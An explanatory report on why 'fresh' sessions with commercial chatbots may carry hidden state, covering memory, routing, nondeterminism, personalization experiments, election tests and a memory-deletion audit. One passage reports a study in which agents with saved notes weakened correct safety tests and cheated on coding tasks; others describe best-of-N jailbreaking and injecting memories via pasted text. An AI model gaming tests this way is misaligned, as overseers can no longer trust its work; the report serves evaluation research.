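# Clean-slate conditions for third-party evaluations of commercial AI models

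## What a fresh start means and where hidden state can sit

In a third-party evaluation, a person or organization outside an AI company (the evaluator) tests that company's model. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly rely on outside results when they judge whether a model is safe to release. A new session is one conversation or agent run that the provider presents as starting fresh, and evaluators usually assume that it does.

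Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot helps with a dangerous request. The evaluator opens 100 new chats, pastes the same request into each, and gets 93 refusals and 7 answers. Evaluators usually read this as a 7% failure rate, with a standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93 / 100), or about 2.6 percentage points.

That reading depends on the chats being 100 separate draws from one system, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The product may have saved a note in chat 3 that this user studies AI safety, and added the note to every later chat. A filter may have become stricter after twenty suspicious questions from one account. The provider may have recognized the evaluator's email domain, or released an update between chats 50 and 51. The seven answers may also be due to chance.

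If the chats influence one another, the error bar is too narrow. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of chats and ρ is the average correlation between two of them. With a ρ of only 0.05, the 100 chats carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error grows to about 6.2 points. This kind of correction doesn't help if the saved note changed the refusal rate itself, because the evaluator has then measured the wrong rate.

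### The clean-slate condition

The clean-slate condition is the requirement that answers depend only on the prompt and the declared configuration, and not on earlier use or on who is asking. Let x be everything the evaluator types or supplies in the session, and c the configuration that the provider has declared: model version, settings, tools and so on. Let h be the history of everything anyone sent to the service before, and e the identity of the requester. For an answer y, the condition is

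P(y | x, c, h, e) = P(y | x, c), for every h and every e.

The probabilities are independent of history if they do not change when h changes and e is fixed, and independent of identity if they do not change when e changes and h is fixed. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, a memory feature that works identically for all customers breaks independence from history, while a special version for government testers breaks independence from identity.

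Independence from h and independence from identity also serve different purposes. When the evaluator opens chat 50, h includes the first 49 answers. If h makes no difference, the probability of the whole series is the product of the 100 separate probabilities, as the 2.6-point error bar assumes. Independence from identity lets the evaluator say that other customers would get the same system, but it does not help justify the error bar.

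The lunchtime update is an undeclared change in c, not a change in h or e, and the formula is reliable only if c is declared accurately. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a configuration as the exact tested system and test conditions, not just the model's name. The closest published formalism is in Ristea and Mavroudis's *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). They ask which configuration a public model name leads to in a given context (time, user, region, account tier and request path), and they call the name stable if the configuration is the same in every context. The clean-slate condition differs from their test because it concerns how the system answers rather than which system answers. If a provider swapped servers without changing any probabilities, the name would fail the stability test, but the system would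 still meet the clean-slate condition.

Hidden state is stored information that can affect a session but that the evaluator neither supplied in that session nor was told about. The clean-slate condition therefore still allows tests of personalized products. An evaluator can write a user profile, put it into the session and report it, which makes the profile part of x.

Stored data from earlier use can affect the present test, and data stored from the present test can affect later ones. Even if the session is clean, questions that the provider keeps may reach the training data of a later model or turn up in a later test. The playbook calls the result contamination, meaning that a model scores too well because the tasks, the answers or close variants were in its training data, or because it could find them during the test.

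### The path of a request

The weights of a deployed language model, the numbers that training produced, ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, so the model does not learn anything in one chat that it could carry into the next. Any information that does carry over is stored in the system around the model.

The login or access key used for a request identifies a customer and a plan, and the provider can attach a record of past behavior to that account. ChatGPT's age prediction is a mild example. OpenAI estimates whether a user is a minor from the age of the account, the hours of activity, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can change and move an adult's account into a teen version with extra protections. Two chats a month apart on the same account can therefore run under different rules.

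Safety records are more directly relevant to the 100 chats. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warned that, for two GPT-5.6 models, many recent risky requests about cybersecurity or biology could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, including requests on other subjects. That warning was gone from the page by late July, so it may not describe current practice. However, access through the company's programming interface (API) can still depend on past requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a user or a whole organization that sends enough suspicious traffic can temporarily lose access to certain models. The model that a short name leads to can also depend on what OpenAI has approved for the customer. An evaluator testing hacking skills should expect to encounter both the access restrictions and the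 differences in which model a name leads to.

The provider's software next assembles the text the model will read. It begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that users of a consumer product normally do not see. Ristea and Mavroudis note that configurations under one name can differ through gradual rollouts, experiments that give different users different versions, regional deployments and account-specific policies. The software may then add account memory, which consists of facts or past chats stored for the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. The model receives all of this as one body of text, so a remembered note affects the output much as if the evaluator had typed it.

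A router picks which model and machine handle a request. Its choice can depend on server load, the customer's plan or a running experiment. The machine may hold a prompt cache, which stores intermediate computations for the opening text of a prompt. The cache should save time without changing the wording of the response.

Filters inspect the request and the answer, and providers have been moving away from judging each request by itself. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days so that its classifiers can look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. An evaluator who measures refusals with hundreds of paraphrases produces much the same traffic. Anthropic does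 not say that detecting a pattern changes the next answer, but how the classifier judges one chat may well depend on the evaluator's earlier chats.

Hidden state can also sit in an agent's tools. An agent may run code in a container (a small isolated computer), search uploaded files or call outside services. OpenAI keeps the files in a hosted container until the container expires, and uploaded files last until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date. Two agent runs that share a container are therefore not both fresh sessions, even if each starts with an empty chat.

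### Differences that a new session does not remove

Even a perfectly clean service would not give 100 identical replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The condition therefore requires the probabilities to match, rather than the replies. Seven compliant replies in 100 may come from a system with a fixed 7% compliance rate.

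The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the server always takes the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in every response. From the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

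The cause is rounding after each addition, which can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's. All 1,000 texts came out identical with GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

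There is some disagreement about the mechanism. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the varying order in which parallel threads on the chip do their work. Horace He replies that the computation gives the same result every time for the same batch, and that the variation comes from the load on the server. If Horace He is right, the noise need not be independent from chat to chat, since chats in the same busy hour may see similar batches. An evaluator who runs all the English prompts in the morning and all the French ones at night could then mistake an effect of server load for a difference between the languages.

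The size of the effect depends on the task, and small differences can grow over long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. The variation disappeared when they switched to more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

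Refusals seem much steadier. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small open models. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes, which implies a rate of roughly 0.16%. A rerun of 55 candidate cases reproduced 22 changes with standard software and none with batch-invariant routines. Uncorrected rates across a wider set of 15 models ranged from zero to 2.39%, so the rate varies by model, and large commercial systems may behave differently. But at 0.16%, batching would explain well under one of the seven answers in the example.

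Raising the temperature does not remove the effect of rounding, because rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. In practice, the equality in the clean-slate condition can hold only within a small tolerance, which the evaluator has to estimate from repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend taking many samples at a non-zero temperature and reporting error bars. Hidden state becomes a plausible explanation when the answers shift with h or e by more than this tolerance.

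### Three ways to reach a model

The layers an evaluator encounters depend on how they access the model. A consumer product such as ChatGPT exposes them to nearly all of these layers, including memory, custom instructions, the account's record and product experiments. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes offline evaluation, which sends separate questions to a system without memory, from field evaluation, which tests the system through users' own accounts. Field evaluation is closer to what users get, but it is much harder to keep free of hidden state.

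Evaluators need to check whether a temporary chat is personalized. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat stays out of the user's history but can draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Notebookcheck dates the personalization option to August 27, 2026, and reports that temporary chats remain non-personalized by default. The evaluator has to choose the setting before the first message and should record it.

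With a stateless API, the model receives only what the current request contains. This excludes account memory and the consumer product's system prompt, so the result may not hold for the consumer product. The provider can still keep data from the request. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it holds abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. One of its main interfaces, Responses, also stores answers for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off, and cached computations can last up to 24 hours. If a developer continues a stored conversation, use of the API is no longer stateless.

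Eligible API customers can ask for zero data retention, which means that, with a few exceptions, the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that would look for misuse across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that these controls do not cover Free, Plus, Go or Pro users of ChatGPT. The controls mainly address the outward risk. A customer with zero retention can still lose access after too much suspicious traffic, so past requests can affect later access even after the provider has deleted their text.

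Some evaluators get special access before release. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sees only answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning, from grey-box access to some internal values and white-box access to the full system. Special access can come without the safety filters that hide what a model can do, and without the rate limits that keep samples small through the public API. Such access is scarce. Many independent organizations still work through public APIs or short pre-release windows, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

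A new pre-release endpoint has little usage history, so earlier use is less likely to affect the evaluation. But the provider set up the access and normally knows who the evaluator is. The evaluator has also tested a system that no customer has used yet, and, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the model's name is not enough to establish whether the public later gets the same system.

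## How personalization changed test answers for 800 users

Wang and colleagues drew their distinction between offline and field evaluation from an experiment with 800 people. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged into their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through stateless API calls at temperature 1.

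Nine of the prompts were requests for five recommendations on subjects such as films, haircuts, credit cards and restaurants. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test on whether everyday conduct is acceptable.

The researchers also simulated three kinds of user, which they call sock puppets, by adding text before the prompt in an API call. The History version adds a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The Retrieval version adds one of the 100 WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question. The Profile version adds a few sentences about an invented person, such as a retired grandparent who stays active and wears glasses.

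### Recommendations and exam questions

One prompt asked for companies the user might like. Through the API, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In users' own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%.

Wang and colleagues measured variety over 100 responses per group, each recommending five options, for a total of 500 recommendations. They counted the distinct options, checked how often the five most popular ones came up, and calculated the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each option's share of the 500. Entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, if every response lists the same five options, and ln 500, or 6.21, if no option repeats. Users' accounts gave more varied answers than the API on all nine questions and all three measures. The Profile simulation tended to give more variety than real accounts, while the other two simulations gave less.

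An evaluator shouldn't count this as a malfunction, because someone who asks which companies they might like presumably wants an answer that depends on who they are. The exam questions are more worrying, because the right answer is the same for everybody. On one of the two MMLU questions, users' accounts produced all four answer options, including some that never came up through the API. However, the researchers had picked the four benchmark questions because the answers already varied in API runs. The result shows that answers to an unstable question can vary more in real accounts, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens across a whole benchmark.

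The whole-benchmark scores come only from simulated users, because running 514 MMLU questions through real accounts would have cost too much. Ten History users and ten Profile users produced a wider range of scores than ten plain API runs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, in some cases every simulated user scored lower than every plain run.

Wang and colleagues compared this spread with a public leaderboard, HELM Lite, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet led DeepSeek v3 by 80.9% to 80.3%, a gap of about three questions out of 514. First and fifth place were 3.7 points apart, about the same as the spread among simulated users, and they conclude that personalization could completely reorder the ranking. This conclusion goes further than the data, because the order would not change if the same histories lowered every model's score by two points. Showing a reordering would require running the same simulated users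 on all the ranked models.

Another of the paper's figures lacks a control. On 23% of the 514 questions, at least one History user of GPT-4o mini got an answer that did not appear in ten plain API runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 25%. But two batches of plain runs would also differ by chance. An answer with a 7% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in ten runs and a 52% chance of appearing at least once in ten others, so it would look new about one time in four even without personalization. Most exam questions have more stable answers than that, so the baseline is probably well below 25%, but the paper does not report it.

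### Memory or something else in the product

The drop from 93% to 35% is too large to be chance, so the products and the API behaved differently. Memory could have widened the range of companies, but so could the product's system prompt, web search, the customer's location or a different temperature. The study did not compare the same accounts with memory on and off, which would have isolated memory's effect.

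The simulated users avoid this problem because only the added text changed. Their results are better evidence that personal context alters answers, although pasting in a whole unrelated conversation is a much cruder intervention than adding a line or two of saved memory.

It is also unclear how much the answers depended on who was asking. Let θ be the chance that the product recommends Tesla to a given account. Perhaps θ was 0.35 for every account, so the product's answers varied more than the API's but it treated all users alike. Or perhaps 35% of accounts always got a Tesla recommendation and the rest never did. The variance of the answers equals the average of θ(1 − θ) plus the variance of θ between accounts, which in both cases comes to 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Participants asked each question only once, so the recommendation rate fits both explanations equally well. Only the second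 would violate the clean-slate condition's requirement that answers not depend on the user's identity. Asking each question a few times per account would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

The survey may have increased personalization, because it told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions if they wanted to use them in daily life. The sample was also somewhat self-selected. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 806 dropped out, some because they did not want to log into a chatbot account. Participants were told to use a new chat, but four of the 32 usable chat links that the researchers checked contained earlier conversation. Wang and colleagues say their main conclusions do not rely on the chats being independent. That is fair for the broad finding that answers from accounts and the API differ, but leftover conversation is another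 possible cause of the difference.

### Newer models and safety behavior

Both models are now old. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, list GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the free consumer models in June 2026, and the 2025 effects may differ in size on these models. The general problem seems to persist. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion given in its title. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which audits chat interfaces against API endpoints, warns that silent updates keep changing both. Like the Tesla figures, comparisons between whole interfaces don't identify the cause of the differences.

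More recent experiments vary the memory itself, and some look at safety. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) compared six frontier models, including Claude Fable models and GPT-5.6, in sessions with and without memory. In one setting, an agent legitimately repaired outdated software tests and saved notes about the work. In later sessions, agents with those notes weakened correct tests that caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. The increase was larger for the stronger Sonnet and Opus models, so better models may not solve the problem.

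This is a serious problem for anyone who tests agents only with an empty memory. The earlier work was ordinary maintenance, and nobody had attacked these agents or planted anything.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversation rather than as agents. They put 4 to 16 invented memories into the system prompt and then asked a question, which is roughly how they believe the large chatbots handle memory. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% when a memory from one part of life could intrude on an unrelated question, and 97% when a stored belief could make the model agree with the user instead of giving an objective answer.

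Those rates come from cases chosen for difficulty, so they don't estimate how often users meet the problem. For example, a provider couldn't use the 97% rate to calculate how many of its users were flattered. A search procedure generated variations of each case, scored them by how badly three target models failed, and kept developing the variations that caused the worst failures. The researchers then checked the cases on three other models and had people review them for realism. The resulting cases are plausible and difficult, which makes them useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses.

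Personalization can also change whether a model refuses a request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines how personal memories can make a harmful request look justified, and reports that the effect depends heavily on what the user profile contains. An evaluator who tests one bland profile and sees no change in refusals has learned little about other profiles.

### The election tests

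The differences between product and API became the subject of a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers used common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to ask about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

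NPR covered the test in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible on its face. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several protections that are part of its consumer product, Claude.ai. The Claude.ai system prompt includes instructions on political neutrality. A banner directs people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude can also look up recent information if web search is enabled, and in Anthropic's own tests Sonnet 4.6 started a search on 95% of questions about the midterms.

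Not all of these protections would affect the error rate. Neutrality instructions are unlikely to correct a wrong registration deadline. The banner gives the voter a better source but doesn't correct a wrong answer, and a tester who saves only the text of the answer will miss the banner. Web search matters most, because without it a model can draw only on its training data. The testers collected about ten citations per answer on average, so search was clearly running on many of the services, but an average over seven services doesn't establish that it ran on every request to Claude.

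The nonprofit's reply is more direct evidence, because if Claude was wrong about as often on the web, missing safeguards cannot explain much of the error rate. But Gardner's summary gives no separate rates for the two interfaces, and "comparable" could cover a difference of several points. The testers could settle this by publishing both rates for the same questions on the same days, along with the search setting.

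De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models 20 election questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for 2,400 answers in total. Five of the models answered through an API with web search on and no earlier conversation. The researchers acknowledge that these endpoints may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products, and that real users bring saved profiles and earlier chats.

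Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed the questions into its chatbot by hand from clean research accounts. They used its memory reset command after every prompt but say they cannot rule out some carryover. The API answers avoided this problem, but they may differ from what the commercial products would give. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%, though the researchers warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others. They also ran each prompt only once, so small gaps between models may be noise.

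Other researchers are collecting data directly from users. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who think it is too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

### Clean baselines and realistic histories

These cases support an objection to the clean-slate condition. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot with an empty memory for long, so an evaluator who requires one may be testing a system that few customers use. Wang and colleagues give the example of an educational model that passes its safety tests offline, then becomes less factual or less safe as it accumulates a history with a child. Liang and colleagues used agents to show that something similar can happen in a controlled setting.

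Without a clean slate, however, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot refuses less often on an account with six months of use. The evaluator cannot tell whether a memory or something else about the account or the product caused this. Other evaluators also cannot repeat the test, because they don't have that account.

A better answer is to keep the clean baseline and add declared histories, which the clean-slate condition allows. Let q be the test question and m a set of memories that the evaluator has written and published, with c the declared configuration as before. The effect of the memories on the failure rate is then

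Δ(m) = P(failure | m, q, c) − P(failure | no memories, q, c).

Both terms need to be measured from a clean slate. If the product adds a hidden note from last week's testing, the evaluator no longer knows which memories affected either one.

To estimate what customers experience, the evaluator weights each history by the share of users who have one like it. Suppose a chatbot helps with a dangerous request 7% of the time with no memories and 25% of the time with a note that the user teaches chemistry. If 4% of users have such a note and the rest get the 7% rate, the overall rate is 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 25%, or about 7.7%. The average barely changes, although the rate for teachers more than triples. The average is also the wrong measure for misuse, because an attacker can tell the chatbot to remember that they teach chemistry. To assess misuse, the evaluator should report the rate for the worst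 history found and how hard they searched for it.

How well this approach works depends on how realistic the histories are. In the 2025 study, answers varied more across Profile users than across real accounts, and less across the other simulated users, so none of them was a faithful substitute. Even a simulation that matched the overall variation could produce the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating simulated users against field data, and ask providers to release anonymized or realistic synthetic profiles and to explain how personalization works. Without something like that, outside evaluators have to guess how to weight the simulated histories.

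Liang and colleagues found that the trouble arose partly when agents wrote notes that were too general and partly when they later acted on those notes. An evaluator who pastes in a list of facts tests only the second stage. A fuller test would use several fresh accounts. The evaluator would run the same scripted sessions on half of them, so that the product writes its own memories, and then put the test question to all of them in new chats. Comparing the accounts without a history to the API would show the effect of the product's other layers, which Anthropic and the nonprofit disagreed about. Comparing the two groups of accounts would show the effect of the history.

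## Account memory that survives deletion

Opening a new account for every test is slow, so an evaluator may prefer to clear an old one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have controls for switching memory off and deleting what it has stored. Whether these controls produce a clean slate depends on where the product keeps information about the user and whether deletion removes every copy.

### What a memory product stores

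The simplest account memory is a list of saved facts. A user can add to it by asking the chatbot to remember something, but the chatbot often adds entries without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites work by Dash and colleagues in which users had initiated only 4% of ChatGPT's memory entries.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes "dreaming", a background process that picks useful information out of a user's chat history. OpenAI's newer version of memory keeps a running summary of the user instead of a list, and can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude writes short memory entries, sorted by topic, during chats. On paid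 plans it can also search old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call visible to an evaluator.

Some stored information does not appear on any memory screen. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations for use in rare, high-risk situations. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and treats them as separate from memory. The announcement describes no way for a user to view or delete them, and switching memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using such safety context.

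People who test the same subjects are the most likely to trigger these notes. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, the change improved safe responses by 39% for suicide or self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. An evaluator who sends 100 prompts about self-harm from one account could therefore measure a more cautious system than someone who asks once would encounter. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

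### How the FORGETMENOT audit worked

Jarin and colleagues measured what five products retain: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes in 11 categories, from favorite food and blood type to bankruptcy and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult, so that a correct answer would point to memory rather than a good guess.

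They checked rarity with perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2, an early and small language model, assigns to the i-th of a value's n tokens. Less predictable values have higher perplexity. For a Social Security number, they generated 100 random candidates and picked one with high perplexity. For a name or an illness, they compared the value with common alternatives.

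A browser script then fed these facts to free accounts in one of two ways. In ordinary training, the invented person mentioned the facts over about 13 chats while getting help with tasks such as emails and budgets, and never asked the product to remember anything. In the other method, which the researchers call stealth memory injection, the script pasted in a document that contained the facts along with phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a routine task such as a summary of the document.

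The researchers asked their questions under three memory settings. In the first, they kept both the account's chats and its saved memory. In the second, they deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. In the third, they deleted both and waited 48 hours.

Under each setting, the script sent five kinds of question. One was general ("What do you remember about me?") and one asked about each attribute by name. The other three were indirect: a task that required the fact, an urgent fill-in-the-blank prompt, and a scenario that combined a claim of authority with time pressure. With three repeats of each test, the script ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample.

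### What users could see and what questions recovered

After ordinary training, with chats deleted but saved memory kept, ChatGPT's memory screen displayed 39.8% of the attributes, Replika's 38.6% and Claude's 25.3%. Gemini's and Copilot's displayed none. Asking directly about each attribute recovered an average of 21.2 percentage points more than the screens displayed.

That average includes Gemini and Copilot, for which everything the questions recovered counts as hidden because the visible memory was empty. The average gap across the other three products is 13.6 points, and most of it comes from ChatGPT, which has a gap of 31.3.

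Claude's screen was incomplete even though its gap was zero. The screen listed 21 attributes and the direct questions also recovered 21, but all methods together found 26. Claude's answers revealed five attributes that the screen omitted, and the direct questions missed five that were found elsewhere.

Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to internal memory that users cannot inspect. This is plausible, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details. But there are at least two other explanations: a deleted chat may still be in the system, or the chatbot may have inferred one attribute from another, since a chatbot with a saved home address can also give the state, country and ZIP code. In any of these cases, an evaluator can't determine from a clean memory screen what could affect the next answer.

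The pasted documents raised the share of attributes recovered by any method from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Claude had stored no names, phone numbers or other identifiers after ordinary training, but stored half of them after the pasted text. An evaluator whose test documents contain "remember this" or "save this" may therefore unintentionally write to the account's memory.

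### What remained after deletion

The table gives the share of direct questions answered with the planted value. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary training, and the last is for pasted text. The first figure for Replika follows from the published average over the five products.

| Product | Chats deleted, saved memory kept | Both deleted | Both deleted, after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
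| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

After ordinary training, deleting the saved memory made almost no difference to Copilot and only a modest difference to ChatGPT. ChatGPT still gave details such as ulcerative colitis, an approved H-1B work visa and the person's estrangement from their parents.

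Deletion worked much better for Claude and Gemini. Each figure rests on about 500 answers (83 attributes, two personas and three repeats), so Claude's 0.6% is about three answers. A grader that errs 1% of the time could produce that many alone. The 5.0% after pasted text is too high to be grading error alone. Gemini's 0.0% doesn't mean nothing remained, because indirect questions still elicited the planted value 2.9% of the time.

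### Guesses, delays and missing controls

The obvious control is an account that never saw the persona. Jarin and colleagues report no such run, so the rate of lucky guesses is unknown. If g is the chance of guessing a value and s is the share of answers that draw on retained information, the observed rate is

r = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (r − g)/(1 − g).

With ChatGPT's r of 26.7%, a guess rate of 10% would leave s at about 19%. A guess rate of 26.7% would leave nothing.

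Rare values help distinguish retention from guessing, but some attributes, such as gender, marital status, blood type and the number of children in a household, have only a few plausible values. The rates after deletion were highest for life events, at 20.0%, and much lower for identifiers such as passport numbers, which are almost impossible to guess. Either guessing or retention could explain this difference, because the products stored fewer identifiers to begin with.

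Copilot's results include a partial control, since the same two personas and questions gave 23.8% after one kind of training and 1.9% after the other. Guessing should succeed about equally often in both cases, so it probably accounts for no more than about 2 points of the 23.8. The rest looks like real retention. It's unclear why deletion failed in one case and nearly succeeded in the other, but a missed step or a slow server could explain the difference.

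ChatGPT's two rates are nearly equal, so they don't provide a similar limit. A constant guess rate would produce that pattern, and so would deletion that failed equally in both cases. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of it, given the specific medical and family details. The researchers could estimate the guess rate without new data by grading the answers about one persona against the other persona's values. Pulipaka and colleagues ran a comparable control in their benchmark of harmful memory use. When they randomly swapped memories between test cases, failures from irrelevant memories fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which separated the effect of particular memories from the models' baseline.

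The audit's own questioning may also have contaminated its results. Before the final deletion, the accounts apparently went through two rounds of questions, and these created many more chats that repeated the facts. If memory stayed on afterward, one leaked fact could have entered a new chat or memory entry and come up again in later repeats.

The audit's 48-hour wait is much shorter than the periods OpenAI gives. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately and that the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal obligations. OpenAI also warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate. The audit therefore doesn't show that OpenAI missed its deadline. But OpenAI says that deleting a saved memory prevents its use in future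 personalization, and a user would reasonably expect that to take effect within two days.

Gemini's results suggest that memories may take time to disappear after deletion. Google's documentation described an option to delete all of Gemini's memories, but the test accounts lacked it. The researchers instead repeated the procedure they had already used to delete chats, yet the rate fell from 10.3% to zero, possibly because more time had passed. Repeating the questions after 35 days would distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The difference hardly matters to an evaluator who tests an account two days after clearing it, since memories could remain in either case.

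Two personas are too few to estimate how often deletion fails. The 500 answers behind each figure come from a handful of deletions, and Copilot's results suggest that outcomes can vary widely from one deletion to another. Free accounts lack some features, such as Claude's search of old chats, so paid accounts may retain more. Anthropic moved its users to a redesigned memory over the summer, so the figures for Claude may not describe the current version.

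I would treat the audit as good evidence that clearing an account can fail, and as weak evidence for ranking the five products.

### Memories that shape answers without appearing in them

In the audit, what a chatbot disclosed depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so an evaluator who asks it what it remembers instead of checking the memory screen may miss stored information. Copilot denied knowing a user's birth date when the script asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to an indirect prompt. With all memory on, Replika never gave the legal name when asked directly, but gave it 75% of the time in response to the urgent and scenario prompts. Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send emails on the user's behalf after the pasted-text training. Of the 83 attributes, 59 each appeared in at least one email, although the current conversation had not supplied them.

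A memory system can store a fact and fail to find it. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems for AI agents on 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics. Reconstructions of the users scored about 0.6 out of 1 when they drew on everything a system had stored, and lower when they drew only on the five items that the system's own search returned for each characteristic. A fact that one search misses may still turn up in a later test, if a prompt matches the stored wording better.

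A memory can also affect an answer that never mentions it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and then asked for something harmless, such as a list of numbers. All eight refused direct requests for the secret, but many also tended to leave it out of their lists. A model that chose two-digit numbers evenly would produce any given number 1% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced the secret number only about 0.37% of the time.

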